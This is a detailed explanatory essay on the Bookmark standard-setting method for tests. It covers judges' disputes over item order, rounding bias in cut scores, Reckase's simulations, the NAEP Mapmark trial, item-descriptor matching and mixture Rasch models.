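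Disagreeing with the item order can also shift the average cut score. Suppose a judge's standard is an ability of 1.30, but she misjudges the location of each item by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits. Without these errors, her cut score would be 1.11 whichever of two instructions she followed. With them, it averages 0.94 if she marks the first item that seems too hard, because a single item that wrongly looks hard can make her stop early. It averages 1.27 if she marks the last item that seems manageable, because a single item that wrongly looks easy can make her place the mark too late.

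### Why judges see a different order

Lin reports two explanations that Lewis and Green gave in 1997 for why judges disagree with the order of the items. Judges come from places with different curricula, and they may be poor at estimating difficulty.

A teacher whose district covers probability early will find the probability items later in the booklet than she expects. She may be right about her own pupils, but the cut score applies to the whole state, so the statewide order is the relevant one.

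Judges can be very wrong about how difficult an item is. AQA reproduces Angoff ratings and Rasch difficulties for ten items from one test. The hardest of the ten, Item 16, had a difficulty of 2.44 logits. Under the Rasch model, borderline candidates had a 55 per cent chance of answering it correctly, but the judges' average estimate was 90 per cent, which made it the fourth easiest by their ratings. In a Bookmark booklet of these items, Item 16 would have come last, after several that the judges thought were much harder.

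Wrong answer options may explain some of these surprises. The Yellowstone question that Cizek and colleagues reproduce asks which subheading best fits two paragraphs. The correct option is about dramatic news reports of a fire, and one of the wrong options is "Effects of the Yellowstone Fire". A pupil who has understood that the passage is about a fire could easily choose it. A judge who sees an asterisk beside the right answer may not notice the temptation, and may wonder why such a simple question is on page 35. (People can make similar mistakes when they guess which tasks an AI system will find hard.)

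Sometimes the booklet's order is wrong. Schagen and Bradshaw, whose work AQA reviews, point out that some pupils run out of time before they reach the last questions. If statisticians count those blanks as wrong answers, the questions seem harder than they are. Statisticians can avoid this by treating unreached questions as ones the pupil never saw.

The order of items with similar difficulties is uncertain. AQA's first trial used answers from 1,300 candidates. With that many, the difference between two Rasch difficulties has a standard error of roughly 0.09 logits, which is about the average distance between neighbouring items in a 50-item booklet spanning four logits. Some neighbours will therefore be in the wrong order by chance. This does little harm, because swapping two items with nearly equal locations hardly moves the cut score. Disagreements about items like Item 16, which the judges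 misplaced by about two logits, do more harm.

### How often it happens

Lewis and Green thought that disordinality was a problem in virtually every application of the method. According to Lin, 15 per cent of the judges on the Alaska graduation panel of 2001 disagreed or somewhat disagreed with the order of the items, and another 14 per cent were neutral. The question was about the booklet in general, so a judge who disputed three or four items could still have said that she agreed with the order. Those items can matter a good deal if they are near her bookmark.

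The same problem arose in AQA's two trials, one on a general studies test and one on a science test. The judges were item writers and examiners, who should know better than most people what makes a question hard, but in both trials they struggled to accept that some items were harder than the ones before. Their bookmarks varied widely, whereas the Angoff estimates that the same judges made for one grade in the first trial agreed reasonably well. We can't tell from the trials how much of the variation came from disputes about the order, because the judges also found the 67 per cent criterion difficult. But AQA concluded that the method had not fully delivered one of its main advantages, which is that judges should not have to think about the relative difficulty of the items. AQA did not pursue the method after the trials.

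### Items that share a passage

Reading tests have another source of disagreement. Suppose a judge thinks that a borderline pupil can understand a short story but not an encyclopedia article. If the story's questions are on pages 3, 8 and 15 of the booklet and the article's are on pages 5, 9 and 12, she cannot place her bookmark after all of the story's questions and before all of the article's.

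Something similar happened on a passage-based test whose booklet ordered the items by their difficulty under the Rasch model. The judges disagreed about the correct order, and the panel's description of the passing standard referred to the difficulty of the passages as well as the items. Answers to questions on the same passage also violated local independence.

If the Rasch model had put the items in the wrong order, a better model might have brought the booklet closer to the judges' view. A later reanalysis tested this by recalculating the item locations with two other models. One was the three-parameter model. The other was a bifactor model, which gives each examinee a general ability and a separate quantity for each passage, representing how well she happened to understand it. In the simplest form of such a model, the chance of success is:

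P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + s − b)))

Here s is the examinee's advantage or disadvantage on that passage, and it averages zero across examinees. If s has a standard deviation of one logit, examinees of the same ability will perform very differently on a passage, which flattens the average curve of each item in it. An item's location under RP67 is then about 0.82 logits above its difficulty instead of 0.71. A strong passage effect therefore moves items later in the order, but only by about a tenth of a logit.

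In the reanalysis, all three models produced a very similar order once hard items with low discrimination were left out. Those are the items we would expect to move, because their curves are gentle. (A similar order doesn't guarantee a similar cut score, since a new model can also change the distances between items.)

More importantly, the items that moved most between models were not the ones whose positions the judges had disputed most, so changing the model did not solve the problem of disordinality. This was only one test, but it suggests that the order the judges objected to came from how the pupils had answered, which any reasonable model will reflect.

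### Do judges follow the order or the content?

Judges who dispute the order must be reading the items. This is reassuring, because a judge could instead read very little, trust the booklet, and choose a page that feels about right.

Shuffling the booklet can show whether a judge is reading the items or relying on their position. Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and Gerrow studied the effect of random item order in 2011. Suppose we shuffle our test into the order 4, 9, 1, 6, 10, 2, 7, 3, 8, 5. A judge with a standard of 1.30 who reads the content will find item 9 on the second page, think it too hard for the borderline examinee, and either stop there or complain that the booklet makes no sense. A judge who relies on position will put her bookmark on about page 7, as she would in the correct booklet. The comparison should use the pages they mark. Their cut scores mean little, because in a shuffled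 booklet the location of the item just before the bookmark doesn't indicate how hard the earlier items are.

Shuffling the items is a severe test of whether judges read them, but it can't show how much weight judges give to position when the order is correct. Clauser and colleagues' experiment with easier and harder booklets is closer to real practice, and the booklet affected the cut scores. They were somewhat surprised that researchers had so rarely published this kind of evidence for such a widely used method.

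Judges therefore seem to use both the order of the items and their content. If a panel raises no objections, its members may agree with the order, or they may have stopped checking it against the content.

### Difficulty is not importance

A judge may accept that item 6 is easier than item 7 but think item 7 matters more. The testing specialist Michael Zieky objected in 2001 that Bookmark doesn't let judges act on such views. As Lin explains his objection, the booklet orders items only by difficulty, so judges can't favour those that are more important, more central to the curriculum or more necessary for a job. Lin gives the example of a mathematics test on which problem-solving matters more than recall. Problem-solving items are usually harder, so they come late in the booklet and the standard is likely to leave them out.

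Suppose our test is for nurses, and item 9 asks for the correct dose of a dangerous drug. A judge who insists that a borderline nurse must master item 9 has to move her bookmark from item 7 to item 10. This raises the cut score from 1.11 to 2.31 and lowers the share of examinees who pass from 13 per cent to 1 per cent. It also requires the nurse to master items 7 and 8, which may be trivia. If the judge leaves her bookmark on item 7, the standard doesn't require the nurse to know the dose.

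The order also reflects what schools currently teach. Pupils do badly on material they haven't been taught, so those items move towards the back of the booklet, and the standard probably won't hold pupils responsible for them. Lin counts this as a strength, and it is fair to the pupils. But a state whose schools teach fractions badly could end up with a definition of Proficient that omits fractions, even if the judges think fractions are essential.

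Part of Zieky's objection applies to any pass mark on a total score. An Angoff judge can rate the dosage item 0.95 instead of 0.50, but this raises the pass mark by less than half a mark, and a nurse can still pass after getting the dose wrong. Robert Ebel's 1972 method accounts for importance by having judges sort items by relevance as well as difficulty, but it also produces a pass mark on the total. If a licensing board can't accept a nurse who gets doses wrong, it needs a separate section on doses with its own pass mark. The board could use Bookmark to set that mark, but would have to determine some other way that the section is necessary.

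### What panels can do about it

Lewis and Green's remedy was to have the judges discuss the items more thoroughly. This can help when the judges have missed something, such as a tempting wrong option. But Lin reports that discussion did not completely resolve the disagreements in a panel that Skaggs and Tessema studied in 2001. Agreement after a discussion is also hard to interpret, because a judge may have learned why pupils found the item difficult or may have decided that there is no point in arguing with the data.

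The staff could also drop disputed items. On our test, dropping item 6 would solve the problem for the judge who wanted items 5 and 7 but not 6, but it would leave a gap of 0.70 logits between items 5 and 7, just where she needs to make a fine distinction. Different judges will also want to drop different items, and dropping many could leave the booklet unrepresentative of the test's content.

Another remedy is to judge items in groups. In a variant that Wang described in 2003, which AQA reviews, the judges see a chart that stacks items of similar difficulty in columns. They look for the column where a borderline candidate has an even chance of success on most of the items, so one odd item can't decide the result. In AQA's example, each column is a quarter of a logit wide. A 50-item test spanning four logits would have about three items in each column, so the order of close neighbours wouldn't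 matter. But the judges who rated Item 16 misplaced it by about two logits, or eight columns, so grouping would not have helped them much.

After its trials, AQA considered replacing the booklet with a table showing the chance of success on each item at every total mark. For each mark, the table would highlight the item with a chance closest to 67 per cent. Judges would start from a likely pass mark and ask whether its highlighted item was a good example of borderline work. If not, they could look at the highlighted items for neighbouring marks. Judges would no longer have to defend the order of the whole booklet. However, a single item would still represent each mark, and judges would still need to understand what a 67 per cent chance means. AQA had not tried the idea on a panel by 2008.

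Other methods relax the order itself. In item-descriptor matching, for example, Ferrara and colleagues allow a region where items alternate between two levels. Another is Mapmark, which Schulz and Mitzel describe as combining Bookmark with item maps. Within Bookmark, the simplest precaution is to ask each judge which items near her bookmark she thinks are out of place. The staff can then recalculate her cut score with the bookmark on either side of those items. For the judge who wanted items 5 and 7 but not 6, they would report a range from 0.71 to 1.41, which represents her opinion better than either number alone.

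## Are Bookmark cut scores too low?

Judges who stop at the first item that looks too hard tend to stop early if they misjudge some items, which lowers the cut score. Ferrara and colleagues also cite the Kentucky comparison as evidence that Bookmark can produce lower cut scores than other methods. But we can't tell whether a lower cut score is too low without knowing what it should have been.

The usual evidence about a panel can't show whether its cut score is too low. Testing programmes check that the meeting ran properly, that the judges agreed with one another, and that the cut score fits outside information such as pupils' grades. Wyse (2009), in *A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting*, points out that a biased cut score can pass all of these checks if the judges make the same mistake. He agrees with an earlier review by Hambleton and Pitoniak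 that such evidence can count against a method but can never show that it worked.

### Comparing a cut score with the judge's intention

In 2006 Mark Reckase, a testing specialist at Michigan State University, proposed a more direct test. He assumed that each judge has an intended cut score, a point on the ability scale that represents her standard. Researchers can't observe this point in a real judge, just as they can't observe an examinee's ability, but in a simulation they choose it.

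The researcher then works out which ratings or bookmark a judge who intended that cut score would give if she followed the instructions, with or without random mistakes. The usual formula converts these into a recorded cut score. The bias is the recorded cut score minus the intended one, averaged over many repetitions if random mistakes are included.

Reckase simulated a single judge in a single round and varied her intended cut score from −3 to 3, using both the Rasch model and the three-parameter model. The judge set one cut score by Bookmark and another by a modified Angoff method, in which she estimated the borderline examinee's chance of success on each item to two decimal places. He modeled her errors with a beta distribution, which suits estimates of a probability because its values lie between zero and one.

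The Angoff method recovered the intended cut score more accurately than the Bookmark method. Bookmark's error depended on where the intended cut score fell among the items, and was large in some places. Reckase later wrote a book that sets out a general theory of standard setting and uses it to evaluate and improve methods.

### Rounding to an item

Bookmark rounds a judge's intended cut score to an item's location, rounding down under Lin's convention and up under Ahn and Ahn's. The table shows the size of the rounding error for four judges who judge our ten-item test without mistakes.

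| Intended cut score | Recorded under Lin's convention | Error | Recorded under Ahn and Ahn's | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.79 | −0.29 | −0.29 | +0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.71 | +0.21 |
| 1.30 | 1.11 | −0.19 | 1.41 | +0.11 |
| 2.20 | 1.81 | −0.39 | 2.31 | +0.11 |

If the intended cut score is equally likely to be anywhere between the first item and the last, the average error is 0.22 logits downwards under Lin's convention and 0.22 upwards under Ahn and Ahn's. The error can be much larger when the intended cut score is outside that range. For example, a judge who intends −1.00 marks the first item, so there is no earlier item from which to take the cut score under Lin's convention.

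An Angoff judge who intends a cut score of 1.30 does not have this problem. Her ten estimates fall from 0.94 on item 1 to 0.29 on item 10 and add up to 6.97 marks, compared with 6.96 without rounding. Her recorded cut score is 1.306, so rounding moves it by less than 0.01 logits.

Bookmark staff could instead record the point halfway between the marked item and the one before it. For a judge who intends 1.30, that point is 1.26. The recorded score could still differ from the one a judge intended by up to half the gap between the two items, but the errors would go in both directions, and they would average zero if the intended cut scores were spread evenly. The judges would not need retraining.

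Under Lin's convention, adding more judges doesn't remove the error, because every judge's cut score is rounded down. Suppose five judges intend cut scores of 0.50, 0.95, 1.30, 1.60 and 2.20. Rounding lowers the mean from 1.31 to 1.09 and the median from 1.30 to 1.11. If we vary the middle judge's intended score between 1.12 and 1.40, the error in the mean stays between 0.18 and 0.24, while the error in the median ranges from 0.01 to 0.29. The error in the mean varies less here because it averages the rounding errors of all five judges, while the error in the median depends on one. This slightly favours the mean, although the median is less affected by extreme judges.

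### Gaps in real booklets

Operational booklets have more items than ours, so their gaps are usually narrower. In the two state tests in Wyse's 2011 comparison of response probabilities, the average gap was about 0.1. The largest was 0.49 on the science test and 0.90 on the reading test under RP50.

The typical rounding error is more than half the average gap, or 0.05, because a wide gap covers more of the scale and so is more likely to contain a judge's intended cut score. Allowing for how much the gaps varied, the average error for an intended cut score chosen at random from the booklet's range is about 0.12 on the science test and 0.17 on the reading test. The two tests have separate scales, so these figures shouldn't be compared with each other. A wide gap at the far end of the scale does no harm if no judge would set a standard there.

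In his dissertation, Wyse measured the gaps in a 2005 trial for NAEP's mathematics test for 17- and 18-year-olds. Twenty-one judges worked in two groups, one with a booklet of 107 items and the other with 109. The trial used Mapmark, but Wyse analyzed only the first round, which is essentially a Bookmark round with RP67. He calculated the distance from each judge's cut score to the next item, which is the most that rounding could have lowered the cut score.

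The distances ranged from 1 to 4 points on a scale from 100 to 400. Averaged across judges, they were 1.7 points for Basic, 1.9 for Proficient and 1.4 for Advanced. The students' scores had a standard deviation of roughly 32 points, so the largest average is about 0.06 standard deviations. This is slightly less than the standard error that Bookmark panels typically report, and the actual rounding error would usually be smaller. Raising the cut scores by these average distances would reduce the shares of students at or above Basic and Proficient by a little over 2 percentage points each, and the share at Advanced by 0.2 percentage points.

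With more than 100 items, rounding is therefore a minor source of error. An agency can reduce it further by adding items where it expects the bookmarks to fall, though it has to make that guess before the judges meet.

### When judges make mistakes

Reckase's comparison favoured Angoff partly because of the mistakes he gave his simulated judge. Schulz, who had described the Mapmark method with Mitzel, objected in a reply published the same year. He argued that Angoff judges are inconsistent in ways Reckase's simulation did not represent, and defended Bookmark partly on those grounds. One pattern at issue was that judges' estimates tend to be too close to the middle of the probability scale, which fits the research on Angoff ratings that Lin cites.

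Mistakes of this kind do not cancel out. Suppose our Angoff judge, who intends a cut score of 1.30, moves every estimate a fifth of the way towards 50 per cent. Her 94 per cent for item 1 becomes 85, and her 29 per cent for item 10 becomes 33. The total falls from 6.96 marks to 6.57, which corresponds to an ability of 1.07. Her cut score is therefore 0.23 too low, slightly more than the 0.19 by which rounding lowers the Bookmark cut score. If she had intended a cut score below about 0.25, where the expected total is five marks out of ten, the same habit would have made it too high.

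In his rejoinder, Reckase reran the Angoff simulation with estimates pulled towards the middle and found that this affected the recorded cut score. He called for research with other models of judges' mistakes. Schulz's objection therefore holds. Angoff's advantage in the first simulation depended on assumptions about how judges go wrong, and a simulation can't show whether real judges go wrong in that way. Reckase's point about gaps also holds, because it follows from how staff convert the bookmark and would apply even to a perfect judge.

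Bookmark judges make mistakes too, and some of these could lower the cut score by much more than rounding does. We can give 50 items, spaced evenly over the same range, to the earlier judge with a standard of 1.30 who misjudges item locations at random and marks the first item that seems too hard.

| Booklet | Cut score with no mistakes | Average cut score with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 1.11 | 0.94 |
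| 50 items | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The longer booklet almost eliminates the rounding error, but it worsens the effect of the judge's mistakes, because she now meets many more items just below her standard that she might wrongly judge too hard. At a cut score of 0.75, 23 per cent of our examinees would pass, compared with 10 per cent at the cut score she intended. The median of a panel of such judges would also be too low, since they all tend to err in the same direction. If the instruction were to mark the last item that seemed manageable, the average cut score would instead be about half a logit too high.

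Real judges probably don't stop this abruptly. Trainers often tell them to look a couple of items beyond their first choice before settling on it, and a judge who finds several manageable items there should move her bookmark. Discussion may also correct some mistakes. Nobody knows how much of the effect remains, but agencies have reason to worry about it even when the gaps in their booklets are small.

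### The NAEP trial

We can use the 2005 trial to check whether gaps explain why Bookmark cut scores are sometimes lower than Angoff ones. A second panel of 20 judges, chosen to be equivalent to the first, used a modified Angoff method on the same items. Wyse gives both panels' cut scores after the first round.

| Level | Angoff | Bookmark round of Mapmark | Difference | Most that gaps could explain |
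|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 249 | 243 | 6 | 1.7 |
| Proficient | 286 | 266 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Advanced | 318 | 312 | 6 | 1.4 |

The difference at Proficient is large. The Angoff cut score would place 15 per cent of students at Proficient or better, and the Bookmark cut score would place 34 per cent there. Gaps can account for less than a tenth of this difference. Chance differences between the judges are also unlikely to explain it, because the 20-point difference has a standard error of only about 3 if we treat the judges as independent.

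Reckase suggested that gaps might explain the lower Bookmark cut scores. Schulz suggested that some judges placed their bookmarks too early because items seemed out of order, and our simulation shows that this could have a much larger effect than gaps. Wyse adds that the two panels may have understood the description of Proficient differently. We can't tell from the trial which of them is right. We can measure how consistent an Angoff judge is across her 107 estimates, but we can't measure a Bookmark judge's consistency from a single bookmark.

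The same problem makes Wyse's comparison of the two methods' errors uneven. For Angoff, he converted each estimate into the cut score it implied and compared that with the judge's overall cut score. In the first round, the two differed by an average of 36 points at Basic and about 23 at the higher levels. By the third round, after judges had received feedback that included a chart of the estimates a consistent judge would give, the averages had fallen to 19 at Basic and 12 to 14 at the other levels. For Bookmark, he counted only the gaps and left out the judges' mistakes, which is partly why the Bookmark figures are smaller.

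Many of the Angoff inconsistencies cancelled out across items and judges, but not at the Basic level, where the panel's first-round cut score was about 9 points higher than the average implied by its estimates. Some judges gave borderline students a lower chance of answering correctly than they would have by guessing, for instance under 30 per cent on an item where guessing succeeds about 30 per cent of the time. No ability level corresponds to such an estimate, so the 9-point figure depends heavily on how the analyst treats these items.

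Wyse adds this error to the one from the gaps and concludes that together they could explain the 6-point difference at Basic. He adds them with opposite signs, −8.9 and +1.7, to get about 7 points. However, one correction lowers the Angoff cut score and the other raises the Bookmark cut score, so both reduce the difference, by a total of 10.5 points. On his figures, the corrected cut scores would be about 240 for Angoff and 245 for Bookmark, which would make Bookmark the stricter method at Basic.

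The difference at Basic also depends on how the staff combined the judges' cut scores, because they used means for Angoff and medians for Bookmark. Several Bookmark judges set very low cut scores for Basic, which pulled their mean down to 237 but had less effect on their median. If the staff had used means for both panels, the difference would have been 12 points instead of 6. At the other two levels, the choice between mean and median barely matters.

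(Reckase supervised Wyse's dissertation, and Wyse thanks Schulz as one of three people who helped him get the data. The results don't clearly favour either of them.)

### Lower or too low

Other comparisons between methods have had mixed results. In Buckendahl and colleagues' study, teachers using Bookmark set a slightly higher cut score than teachers using Angoff, and Olsen and Smith's two panels of home inspectors set nearly the same cut score. In a 2008 study of an international licensing examination, Davis and colleagues had the same judges use a yes/no Angoff method and then a version of Bookmark. The cut scores were again similar, although the judges may have tried to match their first answer. These studies used different versions of Bookmark, and two of them ordered the items by the percentage of examinees who answered correctly, so we can't combine them into one estimate. But they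 do show that Bookmark doesn't always produce lower cut scores.

Karantonis and Sireci reviewed the research on Bookmark in 2006 and suggested that it may set cut scores too low. At that time researchers had studied Bookmark less than the modified Angoff methods, as *Evaluating Bookmark Judgments* notes, and Reckase's simulation was just appearing. The concern was reasonable, but a comparison like the one in Kentucky could not confirm it. If a Bookmark panel sets a cut score of 266 and an Angoff panel sets 286, the first may be too low, the second may be too high, or both may be wrong.

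Later work supports a narrower version of the concern that Bookmark cut scores are too low. When staff use the item before the bookmark, the cut score is biased downward, but only slightly if the booklet's items are closely spaced. Judges who stop early could add a much larger bias, but nobody has measured this in a real panel. The size of the bias depends on the booklet, the instructions and the judges, so an agency shouldn't add a fixed number of points to every Bookmark cut score.

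All of this assumes that the judge has an intended cut score. In Clauser and colleagues' experiment, the difficulty of the booklet affected where judges set their cut scores. If a judge forms her standard while reading the items, and would have formed a different one from other items, she has no single intended cut score to compare with the recorded one. A simulation can still show how the rules would affect the cut score of a judge with a fixed standard, but its results may not apply to a judge who forms her standard while reading.

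A cut score can also be too low even when it is what the judges intended. Wyse knows of at least one panel that lowered its cut scores after seeing how many students would fall into each level, because the judges were worried about the consequences for schools and teachers. By Reckase's measure, such a panel could have no bias, even though its cut scores no longer matched the descriptions of their levels.

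## What do Mapmark and item-descriptor matching change?

A Bookmark judge must express her whole standard by choosing one page, which is why gaps between items, disputes about their order and the 67 per cent criterion cause so much trouble. Two later methods keep the ordered booklet but let judges express a standard in other ways. Mapmark judges use the booklet for a first estimate and then choose a point directly on the ability scale. Judges using item-descriptor matching decide which performance level each item belongs to.

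### How Mapmark works

The testing company ACT developed Mapmark for NAEP's 2005 mathematics test for 17- and 18-year-olds. Schulz and Mitzel's *The Mapmark Standard Setting Method* describes the four-day meeting in St Louis in November 2004 at which 31 judges recommended the cut scores. A little over half of the judges were teachers, and about 30 per cent were members of the general public. They worked in two groups with overlapping booklets, each containing about 60 per cent of the items.

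Mapmark's first round is a Bookmark round with a better item map. Bookmark's usual map is a list, so a judge can easily miss that two neighbouring pages are far apart in difficulty. In Mapmark, the ability scale runs up the side of the map, and each item appears at the height that matches its difficulty. On a map of our ten-item test, the gap between items 9 and 10 would be twice the gap between items 6 and 7. The NAEP map also had a column for each branch of mathematics, so judges could compare algebra questions with each other. The NAEP judges spent nine hours studying what the items required before they placed their bookmarks.

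In the second round, judges use expected domain scores instead of pages. ACT had sorted the items into 23 groups that tested similar skills, such as angles or multistep problems, and combined these into 16 domains for scoring. An expected domain score is the percentage of a domain's marks that an examinee of a given ability would earn on average. ACT added these scores because one item is a poor guide to a skill. A judge who sees an angle question before her bookmark may think her standard requires mastery of angles, even if most angle questions come much later.

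Suppose items 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 of our test are arithmetic and the other five are algebra. Adding the chances of success on the items in each domain gives these expected scores.

| Cut score | Arithmetic | Algebra |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 70% | 36% |
| 1.11 | 82% | 51% |
| 1.30 | 84% | 55% |
| 1.41 | 86% | 57% |

A judge who thinks a borderline student should score 55 per cent in algebra can choose 1.30. This point lies between two items, so a single Bookmark judge could not record it.

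The NAEP judges first saw the domain scores for the median cut score from round one. A student at the Proficient cut score would be expected to score 90 per cent on basic operations, 45 per cent on multistep problems and 8 per cent on geometric relationships. Each judge marked each score as too low, too high or about right, then picked a new cut score from a chart that gave all 16 domain scores at every point on the scale.

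These wishes often conflict, because raising the cut score raises every domain score, so a judge can't ask for more geometry and less arithmetic. Trainers told the judges to use the level descriptions to decide which domains mattered most, and to give less weight to domains with few items. This partly answers Zieky's objection that Bookmark ignores importance, although a student could still pass while doing badly in the domain the judges cared about most.

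In the third round, the judges discussed their reasons and chose again. They made their final choice in the fourth round, after seeing what percentage of students would reach each level. To discourage judges from following the majority, the staff showed them only the median, highest and lowest cut scores from each round, not how many judges had chosen each score.

### What happened on NAEP

The panel's median cut scores hardly changed after the first round. Basic rose by two points, Proficient rose by one, and Advanced stayed the same. The judges were disappointed that no more students would reach each level, but they kept the medians, and 23 of the 31 endorsed each final cut score.

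Individual judges disagreed widely, even though the medians were stable. In the first round, their cut scores for Proficient ran from 55 to 88 on the scale used at the meeting, with a median of 72. A student at the lowest cut score would be expected to score 20 per cent on multistep problems, and a student at the highest would be expected to score 73 per cent. If the judgments were independent and roughly normally distributed, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 8 points and a standard error of about 2 points for the median. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because judges at the same table had already discussed the items.

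ACT's earlier trials suggest that domain scores partly correct for the response probability. In two studies with RP67, cut scores fell by 3 to 10 points after the first round. With RP50, they rose by 5 to 13 points. We would expect this if judges had adjusted their bookmarks too little for the response probability and then noticed that the domain scores looked wrong. The domain score for a given ability does not depend on the response probability the staff used to order the booklet. On our test, a judge who leaves her bookmark on item 7 under RP50 gets a cut score of 0.40 and then sees an algebra score of 36 per cent, which may strike her as too low.

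The correction was incomplete. Schulz and Mitzel say the cut scores still differed between studies, and that the movement seemed large enough to offset a difference of about 0.1 in the response probability, while RP50 and RP67 differ by 0.17. In the official meeting and an earlier pilot, both with RP67, cut scores rose slightly or stayed the same instead of falling. Staff at the official meeting also circled domain scores of 67 per cent on the judges' charts, which may have encouraged judges to treat that figure as the mark of mastery in the later rounds too.

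The evidence on whether Mapmark agrees with Angoff is mixed. In the trial that Wyse analysed, Mapmark's first round gave lower cut scores than Angoff. Later rounds can narrow such a difference, but in ACT's pilot the Basic and Proficient cut scores rose only a few points. *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency* cites a 2005 comparison by Yin and Schulz among the studies in which Bookmark-based methods tended to give lower cut scores.

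The Mapmark judges rated their method slightly better than earlier NAEP panels had rated versions of Angoff. On a five-point scale of effectiveness, Mapmark averaged 4.28, compared with 4.07 for mathematics in 1992 and 3.59 for civics in 1998. The panels found their instructions about equally clear. These ratings are weak evidence about the methods, because the panels had different members and the civics panel worked on a different subject.

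### Matching items to levels

Item-descriptor matching developed from procedures that Maryland used in the early 1990s. For each item in the booklet, the judge picks the performance level description that best matches the knowledge and skills needed to answer it. She does not have to estimate a chance of success or imagine a borderline examinee. Ferrara and colleagues argue that this suits teachers, who often judge what a question requires, while research shows that people are prone to errors when they estimate probabilities.

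If the descriptions fit the test, early items will mostly match the lower level and later items the higher one. Between them there is usually a threshold region, where the matches alternate. It starts at the first item matched to the higher level after a consistent run at the lower level, and ends just before the first run of three items matched to the higher level.

Consider again the judge who wanted to include item 7 of our test but not item 6. Suppose she makes these matches:

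- items 1 to 5: Basic
- item 6: Proficient
- item 7: Basic
- items 8 to 10: Proficient

Her threshold region consists of items 6 and 7. Ferrara and colleagues describe several ways to turn such a region into a cut score.

| Where the cut score goes | Cut score | Examinees who pass |
|---|---|---|
| First item in the region that fits the higher level better | 1.11 | 13% |
| Midpoint between the region's first and last items | 1.26 | 10% |
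| Point given by logistic regression on all ten matches | 1.27 | 10% |
| First item above the region | 1.81 | 4% |

Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the judge's matches, and the cut score is the ability at which the judge would be equally likely to match an item to either level. This method uses more of the judge's answers than the midpoint does, though here the results are almost the same.

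Ferrara and colleagues recommend the first option, with the judges choosing the item themselves. Taken literally, this option always selects the first item in the region, because the region starts with an item matched to the higher level. A judge would choose a different item only if she changed her mind when she looked at the region again.

The choice of option matters less on a longer test. In a 46-item example from the same paper, the threshold region for Basic runs from 492 to 499 on the reporting scale, and the next item is at 500. Under the rule of three, a single match can still change the region. If our judge had also matched item 9 to Basic, there would be no run of three Proficient items and the region would have no clear end.

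Judges first used the method to set actual pass marks in 2000, for examinations in a large urban school district. On the science examination, five judges' threshold regions together covered items 13 to 47. Discussion narrowed this range to items 20 to 41, but the judges' cut scores still ranged from just after item 23 to just after item 37, and none of them would change theirs. The staff then showed them the pass rates and asked for the first item that students must answer correctly to show that they know enough to pass. The judges agreed on a point between items 29 and 30, which would have passed 64 per cent of students. The staff's question was close to the one Bookmark judges answer, except that it didn't specify a probability of answering correctly.

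Later panels also converged, by varying amounts. In 2007, the range of cut scores for Basic in biology shrank from 17 pages to 2 between the first and second rounds, while in English it shrank only from 9 pages to 8. The judges had seen where they disagreed, so some convergence was likely whether or not their cut scores were improving.

### Comparing the three methods

| | Bookmark | Mapmark | Item-descriptor matching |
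|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the judge must have in mind | The response probability | The response probability, then expected domain scores | None |
| What a judge can do if she disputes the item order | Choose one page anyway | Give more weight to whole domains than to single items | Record a match that breaks the order |
| Where a single judge's cut score can fall | At an item | At any point on the reporting scale | At an item, or between items if staff calculate it |

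Mapmark largely removes the gap bias that comes from rounding to an item, but judges may not be able to use the extra precision. Near the NAEP panel's median for Proficient, moving up one point on the scale raised the expected score on multistep problems from 45 to 47 per cent, and few judges are likely to have a view about which is right. Mapmark also depends on domains that clearly differ in difficulty, so that students at each level have mastered some and not others. Schulz and Mitzel warn that such domains may be harder to define in subjects like reading.

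Item-descriptor matching makes disordinality easier to see than the other methods do, because the judge's record shows the disputed items. But judges still see the items in order, and trainers tell them to expect a run of items at one level followed by a run at the next. A judge may therefore match an item to Advanced partly because it is near the back of the booklet. Clauser and colleagues' experiment with easy and hard booklets gives reason to worry about this. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had studied how judges think when using their method.

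Item-descriptor matching removes probability from the judge's task, but the response probability still determines each item's location. If RP50 replaced RP67, our judge's matches would stay the same, but the midpoint of her threshold region would drop from 1.26 to 0.55, and 29 per cent of examinees would pass instead of 10. A Bookmark judge can try to compensate by moving her bookmark, but a judge who matches items to descriptors has no reason to, so the response probability has its full effect on the cut score. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of response probability a policy decision and want policymakers and other interested groups to help make it, which is more important for their method than for Bookmark.

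All three methods also need good performance level descriptions. In item-descriptor matching, a vague description makes judges unsure of more matches, which widens the threshold region. A Bookmark judge may be just as unsure, but she places only one mark, which doesn't record her uncertainty.

### Replacing the bookmark with a statistical model

Another approach is to look for groups of examinees in their answers. *Setting a standard for low reading proficiency* compares this approach with a Bookmark panel's cut scores for poor readers in the German National Educational Panel Study, which follows people's education through life. The panel's eleven judges agreed on a cut score of −2.11 logits for a test taken by 13,897 ninth-graders, and −1.74 for a different test taken by two samples of adults.

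The researchers then fitted a constrained mixture Rasch model. A mixture model assumes that each examinee belongs to one of several hidden classes. In the usual mixture Rasch model, items can have different difficulties in different classes. The constrained version gives each item the same difficulty in every class and gives everyone in a class the same ability, so the classes form steps on one scale. Across the whole population, the chance of a correct answer is:

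P = Σ πₖ / (1 + e^(−(θₖ − b)))

Here πₖ is the share of people in class k, θₖ is that class's ability, and Σ means a sum over all the classes. The researchers estimated both quantities from the answers and assigned each person to the most probable class. They treated the lowest class as low-proficiency readers.

Suppose the population for our ten-item test has two classes, with 20 per cent at an ability of −1 and 80 per cent at an ability of 1. Someone with three or fewer correct answers is more likely to belong to the lower class, and someone with four or more to the higher one. The model therefore gives a pass mark of four without any judges. But if half the population were in the lower class, the pass mark would be five, and someone with four correct answers would fail.

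The table compares the two methods in the German samples. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| | Students | Adults, 2010–11 | Adults, 2012–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low proficiency by Bookmark | 5.0% | 8.9% | 15.4% |
| Low proficiency by the model | 6.4% | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Share of those rated low by either method on whom the methods disagreed | 25% | 41% | 12% |

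The methods agreed well for the students and the later adults, but not for the earlier adults. Both adult samples took the same test and had the same Bookmark cut score. The earlier sample read better on average and had fewer very weak readers, so its lowest class probably included some people who read moderately well. This dependence on the sample is a serious weakness if an agency wants to apply the same standard to different groups.

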